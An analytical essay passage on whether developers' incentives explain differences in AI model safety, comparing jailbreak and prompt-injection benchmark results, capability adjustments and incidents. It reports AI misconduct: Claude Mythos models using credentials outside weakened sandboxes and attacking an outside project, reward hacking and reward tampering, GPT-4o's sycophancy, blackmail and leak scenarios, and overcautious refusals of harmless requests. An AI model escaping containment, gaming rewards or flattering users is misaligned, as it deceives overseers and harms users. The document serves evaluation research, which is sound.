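Their own rankings also changed between single prompts and longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell for all three Nova models. Extra turns should help an attacker, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in more than length. Settings also affected the results. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate was 88.3% with reasoning off and about 43.5% with it on, a bigger difference than the one between many developers.

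OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's rank can depend on the type of attack. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI searched four models for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It made 1,000 random combinations of publicly known techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 after more than $14,200 of searching. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

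Sol did much worse on prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ranks well behind Anthropic on these results but level with it on FAR.AI's.

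FAR.AI's zero success rates also don't rule out that a more persistent attacker would succeed. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would find a working jailbreak 95% of the time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of a specialist team, reports that the team broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, although this was taking much more work. The team tested earlier models, but the contrast with FAR.AI's results is a good reason to treat an automated search as a minimum standard, as FAR.AI does.

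### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

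The tester, CAISI, had a political interest in the result. The US government had told it to assess "adversary AI", and the commerce secretary announced the findings as proof that American AI dominates. But a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss for that reason. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI ran the weights locally, so any filters in DeepSeek's own app would not have been tested. One of the OpenAI models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer.

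National origin doesn't fully explain why red-team results differ between models. In early 2025, Cisco tried an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful prompts, and SecurityWeek reports that it worked every time on DeepSeek R1 but 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1. It worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. That is two fewer prompts than on DeepSeek R1.

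CAISI's later results for another Chinese developer were more favourable. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model resisted tailored attacks better than other open-weight models did, but less well than closed American models did. It refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, but answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

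CAISI kept the American companies' filters on for these safety tests and added none to the Chinese models. This matches what the public would get from a closed American service and from a Chinese model on their own server, but it can't show how much of the difference in results comes from training and how much from filters. CAISI had access to versions of the American models without filters, which it used to measure their capabilities. Running the safety tests on those versions too would have helped separate the two causes.

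### Refusals, filters and failed attempts

An attack can fail because the model was trained to refuse, because a filter blocks it, or because the model complies but lacks the ability to do the task. Many attack success rates don't distinguish between these causes.

Filters can account for much of a good score. VentureBeat reports that Meta's two filtering tools together cut successful prompt injections on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. It also reports that Opus 4.5's prevention rate was 96% without added safeguards and 99.4% with them, so the safeguards stopped about 85% of the attacks the model had let through.

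A model that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. A tester who counted only completed exploits of this kind would have given Kimi K3 a perfect safety score.

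A model may also resist attacks but complete less of its legitimate work. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, recorded an attack success rate of only 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of legitimate tasks the model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when its material contained an attack. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would often have succeeded. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Across all models in *INFUSE*, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

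### Which protection pays

No developer has a commercial reason to want a model that fails at tasks, because those failures would frustrate paying customers. A developer's commercial incentive to train the model or add filters depends partly on who gets hurt.

Prompt injection mainly hurts the customer. A business doesn't want its agent to send confidential files to a stranger, or to stop work whenever an email looks odd. The developer therefore has good reason to train a model that ignores hidden instructions and finishes the job, with filters as a second defence. This fits Anthropic's strong results, since it sells mainly to businesses. It also fits VentureBeat's report that Anthropic published attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by type of product and number of attempts, while OpenAI and Google published less for their models.

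But Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time and Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google went from the worst model in the earlier competition to the best in this test. It still earns most of its money from advertising, which would not have predicted the change, but it also sells AI to businesses, so customer pressure may have played a part.

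Jailbreaks more often harm third parties, so the developer mostly has to worry about lawsuits, governments and its reputation. A filter for a narrow subject such as biological weapons suits these concerns. The developer can update it without retraining the model, switch it off for approved researchers, and avoid disrupting most other customers. Training a model to refuse more broadly is commercially riskier because the model may refuse harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* measures these mistaken refusals by pairing every harmful prompt with a similar harmless one.

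FAR.AI says engineers already know how to prevent the failures it found in models from Google and SpaceX's AI arm, and that other developers have done so. If customers strongly rewarded resistance to jailbreaks, these two companies would probably have made their models more resistant. The large gap between them and other developers in July 2026 is therefore some evidence that selling frontier models doesn't by itself force a company to prevent misuse.

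### When users control the safeguards

CAISI treats its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models, because users can remove both the filters and the trained refusals.

Prompt-injection results are more useful to an honest company that hosts an open model, because it has good reason to keep the model's defences and add its own filters. Those built-in defences may be weak, though. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in Gray Swan's tracker, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that companies hosting such models need to know that the models behave reasonably by default.

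A criminal will remove any safeguards that get in the way, so the main limit is what the model can do. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

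## Whether the developer predicts a model's safety score

Red-team results vary so much with the attack and the judge that a gap between two models is weak evidence about the companies that made them. A better test is to compare several models from each company and measure how much knowing the developer helps predict a model's safety score. The developer effect is the part of the variation in safety scores that is associated with the developer. It could arise because some companies work harder on safety, or just because some build more capable models.

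### When safety scores measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named the worry that companies could present gains in general ability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models and measured that score's rank correlation (ρ) with safety benchmarks. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

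Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A developer could do well on both by training a larger model, without extra safety work. On other benchmarks, more capable models scored worse. They were somewhat easier to jailbreak (ρ between −0.28 and −0.43) and considerably more sycophantic (−0.67). A comparison that ignores capability may therefore make the leading companies look better on one test and worse on another.

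Capability doesn't fully explain safety scores. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its position in a popular chatbot ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models and also one of the most likely to use the tools. Claude Sonnet 4, also highly capable, was much less likely to use them.

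### Comparing models of similar capability

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 41 models from 12 developers after allowing for capability. They measured capability with 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They measured safety with two tests. In the first, they recorded 100 decisions by each model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. In the second, they disguised 50 forbidden requests with each of three published jailbreaks.

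To adjust for capability, they ranked the models on capability and on safety, fitted a line that predicts safety rank from capability rank, and kept the difference between each model's predicted and actual safety ranks. For example, a model that is predicted to rank 15th on safety but ranks 5th counts as ten places safer than expected. They then checked whether these differences clustered by company, using the 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each.

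The differences between models clustered by developer. Wang and colleagues report an effect size, ε² (epsilon squared), that is about 0 when knowing the developer doesn't help predict a model's adjusted safety rank and 1 when it predicts the rank perfectly. It was 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreak resistance. Knowing the developer would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing a model's adjusted rank by about a fifth for misalignment and a third for jailbreak resistance.

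Some of the gaps between individual models are very large. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%, though the three had similar capability scores.

### Checking the effect sizes

Some clustering by developer would appear even if developer and score were unrelated, because some models in the same group would score alike by chance. If 33 models are randomly split into seven groups, differences between the groups will account for 6/32 of the variation on average, or about 19%. Wang and colleagues found shares of 51% for misalignment and 67% for jailbreaks. ε² corrects for chance, so its expected value under random grouping is about zero.

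Their appendix doesn't print the formula they used. The usual one is

ε² = (H − k + 1)/(n − k),

where n is the number of models, k is the number of developers, and H is n − 1 times the share of the variation in ranks that lies between developers. With the shares in the appendix, this formula gives 0.39 and 0.60, slightly more than the published 0.34 and 0.57. One possible reason is that the standard test ranks the adjusted scores again before comparing them, while the published shares may come from scores without this second ranking. The discrepancy hardly matters for the conclusion. Random grouping would produce an ε² above about 0.25 only one time in 20, and all four values are higher than that.

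That threshold is a rough guide, and Wang and colleagues did not calculate their own probability because models aren't interchangeable between companies. They also added models in stages after seeing earlier results, so they treat their analysis as exploratory. But no single company accounts for the effect. Removing one developer at a time gives values from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks. Without Anthropic, whose models scored close to the maximum, the values are 0.27 for misalignment and 0.54 for jailbreaks.

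The capability adjustment is a bigger concern, because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, and a model can know a lot without being good at carrying out a plan. On both tests, more capable models tended to be safer at Anthropic and OpenAI but less safe at Google, Meta and Mistral. A single line can't fit both patterns, so some of the apparent developer effect may come from a poor adjustment. Even these patterns are uncertain, because each depends on between four and eight models, and four models will show a perfect rank correlation in a given direction by chance one time in 24.

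OpenAI's GPT-4o graded both tests, so it could also have favoured some companies' models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that AI judges from four companies tended to be more lenient towards their own company's model, and that leaving out those judges changed the apparent order of the models. However, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades gave almost the same rankings as a Claude model's grades on misalignment (ρ = 0.97) and a Gemini model's on jailbreaks (ρ = 0.98), so favouritism probably explains little of the effect.

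### Differences within one developer

Before expanding their study, Wang and colleagues ran several older benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows scores, not adjusted for capability, for the 18 models with results on all three main benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task, such as fraud, a model completes when acting as an agent. InjecAgent measures whether it resists prompt injections. In R-Judge, the model reads records of other agents' actions and judges whether they were safe, and the table gives the share of harmless records that it correctly recognised. Higher scores are better in every column.

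| Developer | Models | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.31–0.77 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.61–0.97 |
| Meta | 3 | 0.39–0.89 | 0.31–0.35 | 0.04–0.28 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.34–0.81 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.60–0.88 | 0.64–0.94 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Google | 1 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
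| Alibaba | 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The AgentHarm scores of OpenAI's six models run from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.77 for o3-mini, a spread of about 70% of the range across all 18 models. On InjecAgent, the same six are within 0.07 of one another. Meta's three models are also close together on InjecAgent and far apart on AgentHarm. So a model's developer can be a good predictor of one kind of safety and a poor predictor of another.

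*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of AI agents doing business with one another, found even less of a developer effect. The average share of an agent's emails that were misaligned was 15.2% for five Anthropic models, 11.2% for three OpenAI models and 11.9% for four Google models. These averages had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 10 points among models from the same company. Averages vary less than individual models do, but chance alone would typically give these three a standard deviation of about five points, so the results show no sign of a developer effect.

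This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who studied different behaviour and a wider range of companies. A study of only the top three companies in the AI Safety Index would miss any gap between them and the rest.

### Rankings change with the benchmark

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst score on R-Judge's harmless records, 96% of which it labelled unsafe. It was also one of the weakest models on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model's limited ability may have contributed to its good score.

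R-Judge's official scoring rule gives little credit for recognising safe records, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Across the 18 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.02 with the R-Judge scores in the table. After adjustment for capability, they had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on the jailbreak test, which, like AgentHarm, measures whether a model helps with harmful requests. Safety tests can therefore agree, but mainly when they measure the same thing.

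Safety benchmarks also rank newer models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 recent models on four benchmarks. It measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when they all match. The four benchmarks gave 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and on a test of whether agents break rules to meet targets, but the safest on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection.

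Some of this disagreement may come from how these tests work. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all fell for every prompt injection in AgentDojo and for none in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues interpret the AgentDojo result as a real weakness in agents that follow instructions too readily. But the contrast is hard to explain if both benchmarks measure resistance to prompt injection well. Ten of the 12 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so its scores could hardly have matched any ranking.

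*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on nine kinds of risk, including deception, manipulation and hiding abilities from testers. No model led outright on more than two, although GPT-4o also shared first place on two others. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had the best average score but tied for last on manipulation, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air had the worst average but tied for first on another risk. The two Alibaba models' averages were almost seven points apart, about half the gap between the best and worst averages.

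Anyone making an incentive argument therefore has to specify which behaviour they predict. If they predict only that a company's models will be "safer", supporters and critics of the argument can each pick a benchmark that supports their view.

### Practices and behaviour in the AI Safety Index

The July 2026 AI Safety Index allows a rough test of whether companies with better safety practices have better-behaved models. Its overall grade already includes behaviour, so the test must compare the Current Harms grade with an average of the other five domains. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish this comparison, so the averages and correlations below are calculated from its letter grades, using the standard value of each letter. The institute seems to round grades down, so these averages are probably lower than the unrounded ones. The benchmark scores come from the index's appendix,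 which has none for Meta.

| Developer | Average of other five domains | Current Harms | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.52 | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.12 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.94 | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | 1.12 | D- | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | 0.54 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
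| Alibaba | 0.48 | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | 0.34 | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns of grades is 0.73 across all nine companies but 0.06 among the lower six. The top three companies do well on both measures, but among the other six, a company's practice grades do not predict its Current Harms grade.

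Even that conclusion depends on how the letter grades were rounded. The institute's overall scores don't show for certain how xAI, Alibaba and Z.ai rank on the other five domains. If Z.ai were the best of the three and xAI the worst, the correlation would be 0.87 across all nine companies and 0.55 among the lower six.

The same reviewers also graded both safety practices and Current Harms, which could create a correlation even if practices had no effect on models. Replacing the Current Harms grades with benchmark scores means the reviewers grade only the practices. For the eight companies with scores, the correlation with practice grades is 0.72 for HELM Safety, 0.29 for AIR-Bench, 0.59 for TrustLLM and 0.83 for the Center for AI Safety's tests. All four correlations are positive, so there is some relationship that a developer effect could explain, but its strength depends heavily on the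 benchmark.

The HELM Safety correlation would fall from 0.72 to 0.53 if one doubtful result were included. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that is one of the benchmark's five parts. Random guessing would score higher, so the zero may mean only that Gemini's answers weren't in the required format. The institute left it out of Gemini's average in its table.

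### How little nine companies can prove

With nine cases, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.73 barely passes, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. With eight cases, the threshold is about 0.74. Only the Center for AI Safety's tests pass it, and testing four benchmarks instead of one makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance.

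A weak result doesn't show that practices are irrelevant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of the nine companies in the index would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 30 companies.

Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are added. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge's harmless records (ρ = −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful work and recognising harmless work. The pattern disappeared with 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

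Testing each model too few times causes a similar problem. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a 34-point gap between the highest and lowest average scores, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google consistently in the top group. But it had only ten evaluations per model, and after correcting for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly better or worse than the others.

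Running more tests is relatively easy and makes each model's score more precise. Testing more models from each company makes the estimate of the developer effect more precise. But neither adds companies with different owners, customers or legal duties, so the 41 models in Wang and colleagues' study amount to at most 12 cases for a question about incentives.

### Causes other than incentives

A developer effect shows that models from the same company resemble one another. Incentives are one possible reason, but companies also differ in other ways that affect their models.

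Release date is one factor other than the developer that may explain a model's safety score. Zhang and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly scored 30–33% on resisting manipulation, while many from later in 2025 scored 1–5%. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 4%. That gap may have more to do with the models' release dates than with their developers. Reasoning models also became more common during 2025, and they averaged 11.6% on this test, compared with about 30% for other models. Because the two changes happened together, it is hard to tell from the data which one mattered.

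Model size matters as well. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, the cheaper and faster "Flash" versions of closed models had a safety rate of 38%, compared with 57% for the others. A company that sells mostly small models could therefore have a low average even if it took as much care as its competitors. Selling small models is partly a commercial decision, but it is separate from the decision about how much to spend on safety.

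Companies also want different amounts of caution because they build models for different uses. Wang and colleagues gave the older models harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them and o3-mini 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%. Both were also among the safest models on AgentHarm. Across the whole group, refusal rates on harmless requests barely correlated with AgentHarm scores, so overcaution doesn't explain the ranking in general. But it could explain a particular model's high score, and a bank might accept that level of caution even if a novelist would not.

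National rules may affect a model's behaviour without any choice by the company. On AIR-Bench, which is partly based on regulations, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 came first with 0.94, even though Z.ai got an F for Risk Assessment. Chinese content law might be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because DeepSeek operates under the same law and scored 0.78. GLM 5.1 also had by far the lowest score of the eight models on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that tests whether a model balances caution with helpfulness. Refusing too often would explain both results, since AIR-Bench rewards refusals.

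A developer might also copy a competitor's safety work by accident. Some companies train their models on the output of other companies' models, which is cheaper than producing good answers themselves. If the original model refuses dangerous requests, the new one may learn to refuse them too. The two models would then get similar safety scores even though the companies have different incentives, and the new model's score would partly reflect the incentives of the company that made the original.

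Training on known tests can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues used one jailbreak that other researchers described in 2023, 11 of 22 models refused every request. These models may resist jailbreaks in general, or their developers may have trained them against this one. Averaging results across three jailbreaks spread the scores out, but all three were public, so developers could have trained against them too. Models could also score higher on well-known tests if they recognise that they are being evaluated.

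Skill is the hardest of these causes to separate from incentives. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that differences between companies accounted for 14–34% of the variation in models' capability scores, and attributed this share to proprietary technology. Companies probably also differ in their technical ability to make models safe. That ability and the company's motivation would both appear as a developer effect in safety scores.

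### Data that could separate the causes

Researchers could control for some of these causes by recording each model's size, release date and use of reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for moral judgement, in a statistical model that also allowed for similarities within each family of models. Once it accounted for size, release date was not a significant predictor (p = 0.76), but reasoning was (p = 0.007). The same method would work for jailbreaks or blackmail if developers disclosed the size of their closed models, which they often don't.

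Other data would have to come from inside the companies. Scores for the same model before and after safety training would show how much of its behaviour comes from that training and how much from pretraining. Records of training data would show whether a model was trained on a competitor's output or on public tests. Outside testers could avoid the problem of training on public tests by writing new tests, keeping them private, and having judges from several companies grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

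None of this would separate motivation from skill, because both belong to the company as a whole. Separating them requires incentives that differ within one company. Suppose a developer trains two products from the same pretrained model, one for hospitals that check every answer and one for a free app funded by advertising. The same staff, methods and national rules would apply to both. If the hospital product were safer on private tests, especially on behaviour that hospitals check, customers' demands would be a much more plausible explanation than they are for a gap between two companies. The developer would still have to show that it hadn't given the hospital product a larger model or a stricter system prompt.

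## What changes when one developer's incentives change

Scandals, lawsuits and accidents sometimes change the pressure on a developer within weeks. Researchers can then compare the company's models from before and after the change, which separates the effect of incentives from other causes better than ranking the company against its rivals. Over a few months, a company's founding mission, nationality and most of its staff stay the same. These factors contribute equally to the earlier and later safety scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes their effect.

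Other things change along with a developer's incentives. SpaceX bought xAI weeks after Grok's worst scandal, and Anthropic disclosed its testing incidents, listed its shares, and then announced a delay to a training run. Methods also improve throughout the industry, so a later model may be safer for reasons unrelated to a scandal. It helps to check whether rivals without a scandal improved as much over the same months.

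Scandals also tend to involve unusually bad models. If the safety of a company's models varies partly by chance, the model after its worst one will probably be safer even if the company changes nothing. Some improvement after a scandal is therefore not evidence that pressure worked.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to praise almost anything users told it. Users mocked it in public, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28. The company said that several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before launch had liked it. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

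OpenAI caused the problem partly by training on what its users approved of in the moment. Public ridicule then led it to reverse the change in three days. The reversal was also easy because the previous version still existed.

Two weeks before the update, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The lack of a test for sycophancy explains the flattery better than the shortened testing does, because more weeks might not have helped without such a test.

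OpenAI published new sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (lower is better). In a sample of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI had withdrawn the April version of GPT-4o long before, so the improvement goes beyond reversing that update.

Some of that progress might have happened anyway. Anthropic reported moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1 the same month, without a comparable scandal. Some customers were also pushing for less sycophancy and others for more warmth. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users who missed the older model's warmth protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

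On August 26, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot and had broken its terms of use. The suit can't explain GPT-5's sycophancy scores, because the model was already out, but it may have influenced a later update. In October, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. However, OpenAI designed that test itself, and it had been consulting doctors about such conversations before the family sued.

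### Grok's scandals

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed instructions it had added to the system around the model, removed them and apologised. If that account is right, someone testing the model without those instructions would have seen no difference before, during or after the scandal. The commercial cost seems to have been small. Less than a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

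A worse scandal followed at the end of the year, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. People had been using Grok to remove women's clothing from photographs since at least May 2025.

At first xAI answered journalists with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". It then restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and xAI announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people.

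xAI's long delay fits the argument about harm to third parties. Users got the images they asked for, while the people pictured were often not customers. xAI acted firmly only once governments could penalize it for the harm.

Reuters reporters who tested Grok after xAI announced the limits still got sexualised images from most of their prompts, so the limits left large gaps. Without results for the same prompts from before the limits, nobody can say how much they helped. The number of images on X could also have dropped because fewer people had access or because a fad had passed.

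xAI's later fall to an F in the AI Safety Index doesn't measure its response, because reviewers counted the scandal itself against the company. FAR.AI's 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 concern a different weakness. They do suggest that a scandal over images hadn't made xAI careful about misuse in general.

### Claude after the break-ins

In response to its testing incidents of 2026, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment as they happen.

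Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how successive models behaved in more than 1,800 scenarios. Each scenario took place in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
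|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With this many scenarios, sampling error can't explain a fall from 39% to 3.1%. Lack of ability is also unlikely to explain it, since Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox, so a well-behaved model had to accept failure.

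Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually bad model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began its attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript of the UK AI Security Institute's test, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

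Evaluation awareness could also account for some of it, because Mythos 5.2 voiced more suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models. Suppose it never left the sandbox when it suspected a test and left 39% of the time otherwise. It would then have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to score 3.1% overall. That is a large share, but it may be plausible because the tasks were artificial and the sandbox was deliberately leaky.

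Anthropic had also started fixing its training months before the public knew of any incident. In February it threw away three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. By spring, its staff were producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could check them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10% of them for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

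Public pressure can't have caused decisions that Anthropic made before the scandal. Those decisions didn't fully fix the problem, since Mythos 5 was in use by June and still had the 39% rate. Later models may have benefited more from the fixes.

An experiment at Anthropic tested the effect of training more directly. Researchers trained a model further on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward. The same model without the extra training misbehaved less. Both versions had the same developer with the same incentives, so the difference came from training. This is stronger evidence that practices shape behaviour than any correlation across nine companies.

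Anthropic's April freeze doesn't show why the company improved its practices. Its founding mission could explain the freeze, but so could its customers, who don't want a model that fakes its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face also led OpenAI to pause some of its model training. The two companies have different owners and customers, but they reacted to serious break-ins in similar ways.

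### Weaker promises to pause

Competition has led developers to relax some safety practices. The AI Safety Index's reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. According to Axios, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

Three of the four companies have cited their rivals in explaining their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind argues in its safety framework that one company's precautions benefit society much less if others don't adopt them. When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors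 were racing ahead.

The racing models would predict these reasons, and the companies that gave them have quite different owners and sources of revenue. Comparing developers would miss an effect they all share.

The companies may have had other motives. A developer might honestly conclude that it set its early thresholds badly, or it might use competition as an excuse for breaking a promise it never meant to keep. Behaviour scores also don't measure whether a developer has broken or weakened a pledge. Doing so removes a reason to stop in some future emergency, but today's models could test exactly as well as before.

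### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by then. This decision seems to go against competitive pressure. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers it a substantial sacrifice, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

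Unlike the offers of a joint pause, this delay doesn't depend on what rivals do. The reason for it is less clear. Amodei said no specific incident prompted it, although the break-ins had kept safety in the news for months, and Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before.

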